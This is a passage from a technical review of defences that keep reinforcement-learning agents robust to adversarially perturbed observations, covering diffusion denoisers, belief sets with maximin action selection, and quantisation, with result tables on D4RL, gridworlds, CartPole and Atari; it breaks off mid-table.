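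Yang and Xu tested DMBP with five offline learning algorithms on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data. A random policy scores about 0 on D4RL and an expert about 100. For each dataset, all the algorithms shared one denoiser. The table shows the results for Diffusion QL, an algorithm without robust training. "Replay" datasets come from the training history of a half-trained agent and cover a wide range of states. Action Diff uses the noise scale as its budget.

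| D4RL score | Noise scale | No noise | Random noise | Random noise, DMBP | Action Diff | Action Diff, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 92.9 | 4.8 | 75.2 | 4.3 | 62.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 0.10 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 | 22.3 | 34.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 104.9 | 38.2 | 84.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 0.10 | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 | 9.9 | 38.3 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 | 36.6 | 88.2 |
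| Walker2d, replay | 0.15 | 93.1 | 19.2 | 91.3 | 7.2 | 66.1 |

Against Gaussian noise, DMBP brought the agent close to its noise-free score on every replay dataset and on Walker2d with expert data. Against the Action Diff attack, it helped less on every dataset except Walker2d with expert data, and it gave practically no gain on Hopper with expert data. DMBP also lowered some scores, such as Diffusion QL's under the Min Q attack on that Hopper dataset, which fell from 66.7 to 59.2.

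RORL, one of the other algorithms, already uses smoothness regularisation. On Walker2d with replay data, it scored 89.4 under random noise without DMBP and 89.0 with it, so the denoiser did not help. But under Action Diff, DMBP raised RORL's score from 51.6 to 97.5 on Hopper with replay data and from 22.5 to 62.3 on HalfCheetah. Both results are far above what DMBP achieved with Diffusion QL, which supports the earlier argument for reducing the policy's sensitivity and the input distance together.

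DMBP can also fill in missing readings. It starts the missing values as pure noise and denoises them, repeatedly resetting the known values to the sensor readings with a suitable amount of noise added. With one to five readings missing, agents trained on replay data lost little of their score. An autoencoder trained to undo Min Q has no comparable ability. For a robot with a broken sensor, filling in missing readings may matter more than resisting an attacker.

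The attacks in these tests were weak, though, so DMBP's results are good evidence of how it handles faulty sensors but much weaker evidence of how it handles determined attackers. The attacker drew 20 random observations from the ε-ball, ran them through the denoiser when there was one, and chose the most harmful result, without using gradients. If an action depends equally on all 17 of Walker2d's readings, the best of 20 random draws typically shifts it by only about 30% of the largest possible amount. Yang and Xu also applied the noise to raw observations, so their budgets are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

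### The first observation and the type of noise

The derivation of DMBP's training loss assumes that the agent knows its first state exactly, and in the missing-sensor tests, readings disappeared only from the second step onwards. In the state-adversarial MDP, however, the attacker can alter the first observation as well.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in the naive use of DMBP, which relies on true initial states and requires someone to set the number of diffusion steps to suit the scale and type of the noise. This number determines how much noise the method assumes is present. If it is too low, some of the perturbation remains, and if it is too high, the method may remove real information.

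Their own problem is a sensor with an unknown offset that stays constant for a whole episode, like a badly calibrated joint. A denoiser that starts from a wrong position has nothing to correct it, since the observations and its own history are wrong by the same amount. Ada and colleagues' method, FORL, therefore looks only at changes between observations. A constant offset cancels out:

$$o_t - o_{t-1} = (s_t + b) - (s_{t-1} + b) = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

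If an agent in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A diffusion model generates positions that fit such a history, and a forecast based on offsets from earlier episodes helps choose among them. This works for a miscalibrated sensor but would be less reliable against an attacker who can change the offset at every step. The reported change in position between two steps could then be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon$.

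A simple filter shows why steady errors are so much harder to remove than random ones. Suppose the corridor cart's estimate is 80% prediction from its last estimate and 20% new observation, and that it predicts the effect of its actions perfectly. Its error then follows

$$e_t = 0.8\,e_{t-1} + 0.2\,\delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation. If $\delta_t$ is independent random noise, most of it cancels, and the typical error is a third of the size of the noise. If an attacker adds 0.05 at every step, nothing cancels. The error reaches about 0.045 after ten steps and keeps approaching 0.05, so the filter ends up giving almost no protection. More weight on the prediction would delay the attacker, but a wrong starting position would then take longer to fade. DMBP is more sophisticated than this filter, but none of the attacks in its main tests planned over several steps.

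Later work has tried to handle the amount of noise more carefully. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier diffusion methods, including DMBP, for not separating the perturbation from the noise used in training. Its method, CaDiff, assumes that an observation already contains a certain number of steps' worth of Gaussian noise, so during training it adds that many fewer steps of noise than it removes afterwards. Across six simulated robot tasks, CaDiff's return was at least 14% higher than that of the alternatives. However, the Gaussian assumption doesn't describe an attacker, who chooses the perturbation deliberately.

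DMBP and the autoencoders need clean training data, whereas CaDiff trains on the perturbed observations. *ADG*, a method for repairing corrupted datasets, addresses the problem that diffusion models tend to overfit noisy samples. A denoiser trained on faulty recordings may therefore reproduce their faults.

### Plausible reconstructions can be wrong

The cart rolling towards a post shows a limit that better training cannot remove. Suppose well-behaved carts at this distance are always either 0.06 to the left or 0.02 to the right, equally often. The attacker reports −0.02, which is within 0.05 of both positions. If the history does not show which position is the true one, no denoiser can reliably recover it.

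The output depends on the type of denoiser. An autoencoder trained on squared error gives the average, −0.02, a position that no cart in the data occupies. A single run of a diffusion model would return one of the two real positions, so its answer would look plausible but be wrong half the time. DMBP averages 50 runs, which again gives roughly −0.02. Yang and Xu average to keep individual samples from straying outside the range of realistic states. This makes sense when the possible states form a single cluster, but with two clusters the average is itself unrealistic.

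An attacker who knows the denoiser, which is itself a neural network, can also search for observations that it reconstructs badly. This kind of attack removed most of the gains from Luu, Kang and colleagues' autoencoders. Another attacker could change the content of the scene so that the altered frame already looks clean, as in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

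In all these cases, the policy receives one reconstructed state and no indication of how many other states would fit the same evidence, so the cart swerves left at −0.02 just as it would if its sensor were working perfectly.

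## The case for acting on a set of possible states

If the cart's sensor reads −0.02 and the attacker's budget is 0.05, the cart could be anywhere between 0.07 left of the post and 0.03 right of it. The agent could keep this whole range, instead of relying on one reconstructed position, and look for an action that is acceptable everywhere in it.

Suppose the cart can also brake. Swerving the correct way is worth 10, swerving the wrong way is worth −100, and braking is worth 5 on either side. Each swerve has a worst case of −100, so the cart should brake. This is the maximin rule:

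$$\pi(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max_a\; \min_{\bar{s} \in B(\tilde{s})} Q(\bar{s}, a)$$

For each action, the agent finds the action's lowest value across all states that could have produced the observation $\tilde{s}$. It then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

The rule helps only if some action is tolerable in all of these states. Without brakes, both swerves have a worst case of −100, so the rule ranks them equally. Choosing between them by coin flip would guarantee an average of −45, but the rule always selects a single action.

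### Pessimistic Q-learning

Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng built a defence on this rule in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. The agent trains in a simulator where it can look up the true state $s$ after acting. Each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker sees $s$ and chooses its report with the Min Q attack.
2. The agent applies the maximin rule to this report, with an occasional random action for exploration.
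3. The environment returns a reward $R$ and the next true state $s'$.
4. The agent moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $R + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action it would take in $s'$ under attack.

The agent therefore chooses actions the same way during training and after deployment. SA-DQN and WocaR choose actions from true states in training but from altered ones later, and Sun and Zheng consider this mismatch a cause of the two methods' unstable performance.

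Pessimistic Q-learning may never settle on a final set of values. Ordinary Q-learning settles because each update shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates of $Q$ to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Sun and Zheng give an example with three states and three actions in which two estimates differ by at most 10. The maximin rule picks a different action under each estimate, and after one update the estimates differ by $11\gamma$, which is 10.89 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

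The rule can also be more cautious than the attack requires. The reported state may be $\varepsilon$ away from the true state, and the worst state in the ball may be another $\varepsilon$ away on the far side, so the agent may prepare for a state $2\varepsilon$ from its true one. The agent's history can rule out many of the states in the ball.

### Filtering and propagating a belief set

The belief set $M_t$ contains every true state that is still possible at step $t$. The agent updates it in two stages. It first removes the states that could not have produced the latest observation, and it then moves the remaining states forward through the dynamics:

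$$M'_t = M_t \cap B(\tilde{s}_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \{s' : p(s'|s,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M'_t\}$$

The maximin rule then searches the filtered set $M'_t$ instead of the whole ball. If the budget and the dynamics are correct, this set always contains the true state.

Take a 5-by-5 grid with rows and columns numbered from 0. Gold at (0, 3) is worth 10, a bomb at (4, 3) costs 10, and every other step costs 1. An attacker may report the agent's true cell or any cell directly next to it. The agent is at (2, 2), and the attacker reports (2, 3). The agent starts with all 25 cells in its belief, and the report leaves five. The table gives the exact value of each move in these cells, assuming no discount and no later attack:

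| Move | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 4) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Down | 7 | 8 | −10 | 6 | 6 | −10 |
| Left | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Right | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The agent goes up, and all five candidates move up with it. One lands on the gold, which would have ended the episode, so the agent can rule it out. The other four are now at (1, 3), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 4), and the true cell is (1, 2).

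The attacker's next report determines how much the agent learns. If the attacker reports (1, 1), only the true cell fits. An honest report of (1, 2) leaves two candidates. If the attacker again reports one cell too far right, all four candidates remain. As with FORL's miscalibrated sensor, a constant offset is consistent with every movement the agent makes, and only an obstacle such as a wall can expose it.

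An accurate sensor also has a constant offset, of zero. An agent that allows for an attack therefore cannot narrow its belief in open space, even if its observations are always true.

### Learned belief sets

Nobody can list every possible state of a robot or a video game, so Sun and Zheng approximate the belief in two ways, each combined with a deep Q-network.

BP-DQN is designed for observations made up of a few meaningful numbers, such as coordinates. A false coordinate is usually still a valid one, so the agent cannot detect it from a single observation and needs its history. BP-DQN feeds past observations and actions to a recurrent network that maintains 30 weighted guesses, called particles, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. A second network converts each particle into a predicted state, and the 30 predictions form the belief set.

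DP-DQN is designed for raw pixels. In Pong, for example, the white bar always has a brightness of 236, but an attack with a budget of 15/255 spreads it between 221 and 251. A diffusion model trained on clean frames can remove such changes without any history. DP-DQN draws four purified versions of each frame and applies the maximin rule to them. It also purifies the true frames during training, so that the Q-network learns on the kind of image it will later receive.

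Neither approximation is certain to contain the true state. If all four purified frames are wrong in the same way, the worst case among them offers no protection.

The belief models and policies also depend on clean training data. Sun and Zheng trained the policy in an environment already under attack, with only 30 clean episodes for the belief model. BP-DQN stored the average of its particles in place of the true state. Its clean return on a continuous grid fell from 163 to 102, and its return under PA-AD at a budget of 0.5 fell from 177 to 13. Sun and Zheng describe the loss as small, which is fair for DP-DQN on Freeway but not for BP-DQN. Averaging may have partly caused the loss because, as with DMBP, it can produce a position the agent never occupies.

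### The 2024 ablation

Sun and Zheng tested whether both parts of the method are necessary by removing each in turn. For this test they used a 10-by-10 maze in which gold is worth 200 and each move covers 0.5 units, equal to the attacker's budget.

| Mean return under attack | Continuous grid, PGD, ε = 0.5 | Pong, PA-AD, ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin only | −71 | −21 |
| Belief only | 45.7 | 18.8 |
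| Both | 176 | 19.3 |

The "Maximin only" variant kept the trained pessimistic policy but replaced its belief set with states sampled at random from the ball. It did no better than an undefended DQN, which scored −53 on the grid and −21 in Pong. When the ball is large, an agent that prepares for every state in it apparently can't find an action that is acceptable in all of them.

The evidence for adding the maximin rule to a good belief comes from the grid results. In Pong, the rule raised the score by 0.5 over 10 episodes, which is less than the diffusion-only score's standard deviation of 1.6. Diffusion alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the protection in Pong.

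In the grid test, "Belief only" used an ordinary DQN's weights and a single predicted state, while the full method used pessimistically trained weights and 30 predictions. The increase from 45.7 to 176 could therefore have come from the training, the decision rule or both.

### Separating training from the decision rule

In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng later addressed whether robustness comes from the pessimistically trained Q-function or from the decision rule. If the Q-function itself is robust, an agent could train pessimistically and then act in the ordinary way. Otherwise, it has to track a belief at every step.

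They introduced a training method called PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target). The agent collects its experience under attack using the maximin rule, as in pessimistic Q-learning, but updates its values with the ordinary Q-learning target. They tested the pessimistic and PB-GT Q-functions under both the maximin rule and the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in the reported state.

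The first test used the 5-by-5 grid described above, with episodes capped at 1,000 steps. Each of 500 training runs had 2,000 ordinary episodes followed by 500 episodes of either pessimistic or PB-GT training. For evaluation, Venkatesh and colleagues trained 21 attackers by reinforcement learning, six of which could see the agent's current belief set as well as its true position. "Matched" attackers were trained against the same kind of agent; for the maximin agents, these are the ones that see the belief set. The last column uses each run's lowest return with any of the 21 attackers or with no attack.

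| Q-function | Decision rule | Clean | Matched attackers | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |

PB-GT with the greedy rule did about as well as standard Q-learning. In the worst-of-22 column, the two tied in 75% of runs. Training on attacked data alone therefore added almost no robustness.

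Switching the decision rule from greedy to maximin improved the worst return in 89.6% of runs for the pessimistic Q-function and in 76.4% for PB-GT. When both used maximin, the pessimistic Q-function beat PB-GT in 65.4% of runs. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the decision rule.

The mean returns on this grid support that conclusion less clearly. Starting from PB-GT with the greedy rule, switching to maximin raises the mean return by 102 points, and then switching to the pessimistic Q-function adds another 104. Switching to the pessimistic Q-function first lowers the return by 25 points, and maximin then raises it by 231. The pessimistic Q-function seems to help only if the agent also uses maximin. Against matched attackers, however, maximin made PB-GT slightly worse.

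All of these attacked returns are also very poor. An agent that never reaches the gold loses 1,000 points, so the best defence here still fails most of the time against its worst opponent. Maximin scored much better when the attackers could not see the belief. The full pessimistic method scored −159 against its matched attackers when they saw only its position, and −435 when they also saw its belief. PB-GT with maximin fell from −352 to −611. Sun and Zheng left attacks on the belief as an open problem in 2024.

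### The continuous grid and CartPole

The other two environments provide stronger evidence for the decision rule. The continuous grid has a similar layout, with an extra bomb beside the gold and a barrier. Each move covers 0.5 units, and the attacker can shift the position by 0.25 in each direction. The belief is a rectangle that always contains the true position, and the agent searches nine points in it for the worst case. Against an attacker that tries 32 false observations per step and picks the most harmful, the five-run comparison gave:

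| Mean return | Pessimistic Q | PB-GT Q |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Greedy | −15.4 | −17.0 |

The decision rule adds 16 to 19 points here, and pessimistic training has no measurable benefit. The pattern was the same against attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

History was again essential. Over ten runs, a pessimistic agent with the rectangle scored 2.0 against the search attack. An agent that searched the whole ball around each observation scored −26.0, worse than a standard agent's −20.8.

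In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues took standard agents and added only a belief set and the maximin rule. With the greedy rule, these agents lasted 291 steps on average under random noise and 300 under an attack that picked the worst of 32 random observations. With maximin, they lasted all 500 under both. Because the agents' weights were unchanged, none of this gain can come from robust training.

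Two papers had already paired an ordinary DQN with a cautious rule at test time. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent computes a lower bound on each action's value over the ball and takes the action with the highest bound. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports fewer collisions and higher CartPole rewards with this approach. Neither paper uses a belief set to shrink the ball.

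The CartPole result holds only for small budgets and fairly weak attacks. Learned attackers mostly failed to end any episode during their own training, so surviving them is weak evidence of robustness. Adding a constant error to the pole's observed angle and speed was more effective. At the usual budget of 0.05, the worst such error reduced the maximin agent to 429 steps, compared with 179 for the greedy agent. In a two-run test at three times that budget, the maximin agent lasted nine steps.

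The belief sets on the continuous grid and in CartPole also come from the exact equations of motion, which a real-world agent would rarely have. When Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the equations with a learned particle belief in CartPole, the pessimistic agent lasted only 132 steps without an attack and 11 against a matched attacker. BP-DQN's success in its maze shows that a learned belief can work, but the CartPole result suggests that learning one is harder than applying the maximin rule to it. The experiments included no Atari games and no comparison with SA-DQN, WocaR or ATLA.

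### Caution when nobody is attacking

Without an attack, the maximin agent's return on the small grid was −687, compared with 7 for a standard agent. In 268 of the 500 runs, the full pessimistic method had its worst result when there was no attack.

The Q-function still encoded a route to the gold, since the same values gave a median return of 7.1 with the greedy rule and unperturbed observations. But without an attack, the maximin agent's belief still contained 3.6 cells on average, and about 70% of its episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. Under attack, the average fell to 2.5 cells. This fits the worked example, in which a true report left two candidates and an inconsistent false report left only one.

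Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the attacker's budget is too large for such a small map, since one cell is a fifth of the map's width, but they have not tested this on a larger one. Maximin lost much less clean return elsewhere. It scored 3.7 on the continuous grid, against 4.1 for a standard agent, and lost nothing in CartPole. But in shorter runs on the continuous grid, its clean return was negative at all five budgets tested.

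A wide belief may be only part of the explanation. With the exact values in the table above, the maximin agent goes straight towards the gold despite having five candidates. Errors in the learned values of rarely visited cells could mislead the agent, because a single bad estimate in the belief can change the minimum. The pessimistic training target may add to the problem. Sun and Zheng's original tabular algorithm uses the value of the true next state, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues use the worst value in the belief around it. On this grid, their target can treat the agent as one cell further back than it is, which cancels the step it has just taken.

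As one remedy, they propose using maximin only when the belief is large or the best two actions have similar values, and acting greedily otherwise, but they have not tested this. An attacker who sees the belief might also try to keep the agent in whichever mode suits the attack.

### Weighing states by probability

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, argue that maximin is too conservative in ordinary conditions because it gives a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one. They replace the belief set with a probability $b(s)$ for each state and update it by Bayes' rule:

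$$b'(s') \propto P(\tilde{s}\,|\,s')\sum_s p(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the last action has taken the agent, and $P(\tilde{s}|s')$ is the probability that the attacker would report $\tilde{s}$ in state $s'$.

With these probabilities, the cart no longer brakes whenever it is uncertain. If the chance of swerving the wrong way is $q$, a swerve is worth $10 - 110q$ on average, so it beats braking whenever $q$ is below about 4.5%. Similarly, an agent on the small grid could walk to the gold if it considered honest reports likely.

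Belaire and colleagues penalise adversarial counterfactual error rather than simply maximising this average. They define this error as the gap between a policy's value without an attacker and its value under the current belief. Their version of PPO estimates the part of the gap that the agent can control and subtracts it, with an adjustable weight, from the measure of how good each action is. A higher weight gives a more cautious policy.

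However, $P(\tilde{s}|s')$ describes the attacker's behaviour, which the agent does not know. If the agent assumes that reports are usually accurate, the attacker can choose the states where that assumption does the most harm. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore use a strict minimum, because an average mixes one dangerous state with several harmless ones, and the attacker can pick the dangerous one. A probability-based agent should do better against random faults and occasional attacks, while the case for maximin is strongest when an attacker is present and a single mistake could do great harm.

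### How much memory can help

Both kinds of belief rely on memory, but most of the theory of state-adversarial MDPs covers policies that react only to the current observation. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) studies what changes when both the agent and the attacker can remember. Suppose one state is impossible to disguise and always leads to state 1. An agent that remembers just seeing that state knows it is now in state 1, whatever the attacker reports, while a memoryless agent has to treat the same report as ambiguous. Memory never lowers the best return an agent can guarantee against a given set of attackers, because the agent can always ignore its past.

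Even with memory, an agent is not guaranteed a single policy that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove this with the three-state ring, in which an agent under attack that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, an agent that keeps receiving the report "state 1" must at some point risk moving on. An attacker can send the same reports when the agent is really in state 3, where moving on forfeits a reward. The agent cannot tell the two histories apart, so it cannot improve its result from state 1 without giving up some of the 100 from state 3.

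A best policy exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. To compute it, Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step into two turns, one in which the attacker chooses a report and one in which the agent acts. They then use an existing algorithm for games with one fully informed player, which tightens upper and lower bounds on the agent's value until the two are nearly equal.

Kaplowitz and colleagues applied it to a 12-step version of Freeway with two similar-looking starting positions. They had to add the uncertain start because the agent could play the standard game by following a fixed sequence of moves and ignoring its observations. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.759 with an attacker when neither side had memory, and 0.817 with an attacker when both did. Memory on both sides thus recovered about 59% of the loss.

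Memory can also help the attacker more than it helps the agent. In a constructed two-step game, the agent's value is 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both remember. The agent's first action determines which states can follow. An attacker that remembers this action can tailor its false observations to those states, while a memoryless attacker has to use the same ones after either action.

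The maximin rule is only a rough substitute for solving this game. Its action values depend on the true state and not on what the agent knows, so they leave out the benefit of actions that reveal where the agent is, as walking into a wall on the grid can. The exact solution includes this benefit, but computing it quickly becomes impractical. In Kaplowitz and colleagues' random games, every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The best attack on a fixed memoryless policy, by contrast, takes only polynomial time to compute.

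## Which defence scores higher under bounded perturbations

Only a few studies have tested an input transformation and a trained defence under the same attacks. The three with the most data come from two groups, and in all three the researchers had proposed the transformation themselves and trained many of the rival agents. Their results may still be right, but a narrow win for the transformation is weak evidence that it is the better defence.

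### K-means against two trained defences

Luu, Kang and colleagues compared their K-means quantiser with SAC-SA, a Soft Actor-Critic agent with the smoothness penalty, and with the alternating method PA-ATLA. The average scores over three simulated robots were 4,216 for K-means, 4,196 for SAC-SA and 3,824 for PA-ATLA.

These averages include both attacked and clean episodes, and the clean episodes favour SAC-SA. PA-ATLA's average also excludes the Min Q attack, which needs a Q-network that the agent doesn't have. Over the four attacks that all three agents faced, K-means averages 4,201, SAC-SA 3,947 and PA-ATLA 3,689, so K-means leads SAC-SA by 254 points instead of 20.

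Even this average allows a good result under random noise to make up for a collapse under PA-AD. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest attacked return is a better measure:

| Lowest attacked return | Ant (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no defence | −962 | 1,028 | 1,782 |
| SAC, rounding | 719 | 1,521 | 4,019 |
| SAC, K-means | 4,103 | 2,369 | 4,823 |
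| SAC-SA | 1,021 | 2,504 | 4,505 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,986 | 2,521 | 2,248 |

The attackers of the two quantised agents knew about the quantiser, so neither agent benefited from a less informed attacker.

On Hopper, K-means and the two trained defences score within 152 points of each other, which is too close to separate them given standard deviations of 301 to 653. On Walker2d, K-means scores 318 points higher than SAC-SA, but this gap is also too small to separate them, given standard deviations of 524 and 684. PA-ATLA scores clearly lower than both on Walker2d. K-means clearly beats both trained defences only on Ant, which accounts for 94% of its total lead over SAC-SA in the table.

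The SAC-SA result on Ant is somewhat suspect. Under Action Diff, the agent's mean return was 4,357 with a standard deviation of 1,734, so training may have gone badly in some of the five runs. In the tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, the penalty also did far worse on Ant with SAC than with PPO. Zhang and colleagues designed the 2020 penalty for PPO, DQN and DDPG, so it had to be adapted for SAC. K-means' large win on Ant may therefore be partly due to a poor match between SAC and the penalty.

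The comparison with PA-ATLA also mixes the effect of the defence with that of the learning algorithm, because PA-ATLA has no Q-network and so must use an algorithm other than SAC. Luu, Kang and colleagues also searched for the best bin width and codebook size on each robot, but they describe no similar search for the trained defences.

Scores are comparable only within the same study, even though many papers use the same robots and budgets. On Hopper, at a budget of 0.075, undefended SAC had a lowest return of 1,028 in these tests and 2,979 in those of Nakanishi and colleagues, who used more attacks, including several learned ones. This gap is larger than any difference between defences in the Hopper column above. The two groups may have scaled the observations differently or trained their agents for different lengths of time.

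### Learned codebooks against the smoothness penalty

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues tested codebooks that quantise every reading separately, to one of 8 or 16 values. They did not use a single budget. For each attack, they measured the return at $N$ increasing budgets, rescaled it between a minimum and a maximum, and took the mean as the robustness score:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the rescaled return at budget $i$, on a scale from 0 to 100.

 

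Suppose one agent scores 100 at the three smallest of five budgets and 0 at the other two, while another scores 60 at all five. Both have a robustness score of 60, although the first does much better against small attacks and fails against large ones. The curves also start at a budget of zero, so clean return counts towards the score.

The table gives the mean score over random noise, Action Diff and Min Q, with five training seeds per agent:

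| Robustness score | No defence | Rounding | Codebook | SAC-SA | SAC-SA with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 55.7 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| Hopper | 46.1 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Ant | 44.8 | 44.7 | 53.2 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Reacher | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 72.5 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 85.8 |

The codebook and the SAC-SA penalty tie on Walker2d. SAC-SA leads by 10 points on Ant and by 17 on Hopper, where the margin is similar under each of the three attacks. The codebook clearly wins only on the pendulum. Reacher is a poor test of the defences, because even the undefended agent scores 96.5.

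Learned codebooks also beat equal-width rounding on every task, by 5 points on average. This supports placing the permitted values where the agent's readings occur.

The test leaves out the strongest attacks, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD. This could inflate SAC-SA's score, because PA-AD caused SAC-SA's lowest returns on all three robots in the K-means study. The paper also does not state whether the attackers took the codebook into account. If they did not, the codebook's score could be inflated.

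### Using both at once

Combining the codebook and the penalty gives the highest score on every task except the pendulum. Most of the benefit on Hopper and Ant comes from the penalty. Adding the penalty to the codebook raises the score by 19 points on Hopper and 14 on Ant, while adding the codebook to the penalty raises it by only 2 and 4.

The bound for transformations suggests that the effects of the two defences should roughly multiply if one reduces only the policy's sensitivity and the other only the distance between inputs. On Walker2d, the undefended agent falls 44.3 points short of a perfect score, and the codebook and the penalty each cut this shortfall by 29% when used alone. Two independent cuts of 29% would leave a shortfall of 22.4 points, but the combination left 25.7. The predicted and observed shortfalls are 21.5 and 24.7 points on Hopper, and 31.3 and 32.8 on Ant.

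The defences therefore seem to overlap slightly on these robots. This would make sense if training on coarse inputs also steadies the policy, as the results on low-precision controllers suggested. But this is a rough check, because the shortfall includes lost clean return and the bound does not determine average scores exactly.

The pendulum is an exception because the smoothness penalty lowered the score under the Min Q attack. The undefended agent scored 69.3, SAC-SA 62.5, and the codebook alone 95.0. With both defences, the score fell to 59.8. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the penalty caused the drop. Balancing a pole requires quick corrections to small movements, so a policy that reacts less strongly may be worse at the task.

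They ran a similar comparison offline, with agents that learned from fixed datasets using an algorithm called TD3+BC:

| Offline robustness score | No defence | Codebook | Smoothness penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 59.3 | 67.2 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| Hopper | 39.6 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 41.1 |
| Ant | 64.6 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 77.4 |

No defence helped much on Hopper. The codebook's gain of 1.8 points is the best result from five codebook sizes, and picking the best of five noisy scores would produce a small gain even if size made no difference. On Ant, the combination left a shortfall of 22.6 points, smaller than the 27.3 predicted by multiplying the effects as if they were independent, so the overlap is not a general rule.

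The same paper combines codebooks with RADIAL. In Freeway, each pixel could take only four values, and the attack was ten-step PGD:

| Freeway, mean score | Clean | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN, rounding | 33.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| DQN, codebook | 33.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 |
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| RADIAL with rounding | 33.9 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
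| RADIAL with codebook | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.4 |

Quantisation alone matched RADIAL here without using an adversarial loss. At 5/255, adding a codebook to RADIAL raised the score by 3.9 points, with standard errors of about 1 on each score. This is good evidence for combining them, although an attacker that plans ahead, unlike PGD, might find more to exploit.

Quantisation can fail suddenly, as it did in Pong, where the codebook agent scored −20.3 at 10/255, close to losing every point. Mapping each pixel to one of four values should remove most changes of that size, but if one of Pong's few flat shades lies near the boundary between two values, the attacker can change a large part of the screen at once. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues report that RADIAL did better with a codebook than without one at this budget.

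Yang and Xu's results with the RORL agent also favour combining the two approaches. None of these experiments tested a combination against PA-AD.

### Why the two studies disagree about Ant

On Ant, K-means beats SAC-SA by a wide margin in one study, but the codebook loses to SAC-SA by 10 points in the other. The same group ran both studies, so a difference between laboratories is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

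Which defence scores higher depends on the attacks included and on whether clean return is counted. On Ant, K-means averages 4,631 and SAC-SA 4,452 under the three attacks that both studies used (random noise, Action Diff and Min Q). If clean return is counted as a fourth condition, SAC-SA has the higher average, at 4,995 compared with 4,669. K-means leads clearly in the first study because that study includes PA-AD, under which SAC-SA drops to 1,021.

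The quantisers also differ, since only K-means treats all 111 of Ant's readings together, while the codebooks and plain rounding treat each one separately. Plain rounding did badly on Ant in both studies. Its lowest return was 719 in the first, and in the second it scored 44.7, compared with 44.8 without a defence. Quantising each reading separately may be a poor defence for a robot with so many of them.

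Neither study compared K-means with the learned codebooks, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the quantiser. Running the codebook agent against PA-AD on Ant would help settle this.

### Purified frames against trained networks

Sun and Zheng compared DP-DQN, their diffusion-based defence, with trained defences in Pong and Freeway. They tested two versions. DP-DQN-O uses an ordinary diffusion model, and DP-DQN-F uses a faster, distilled one. The scores under PA-AD are:

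| Mean score under PA-AD | Pong, 1/255 | Pong, 3/255 | Pong, 15/255 | Freeway, 1/255 | Freeway, 3/255 | Freeway, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −18.2 | −19.0 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 18.7 | −20.0 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 19.7 | −21.0 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
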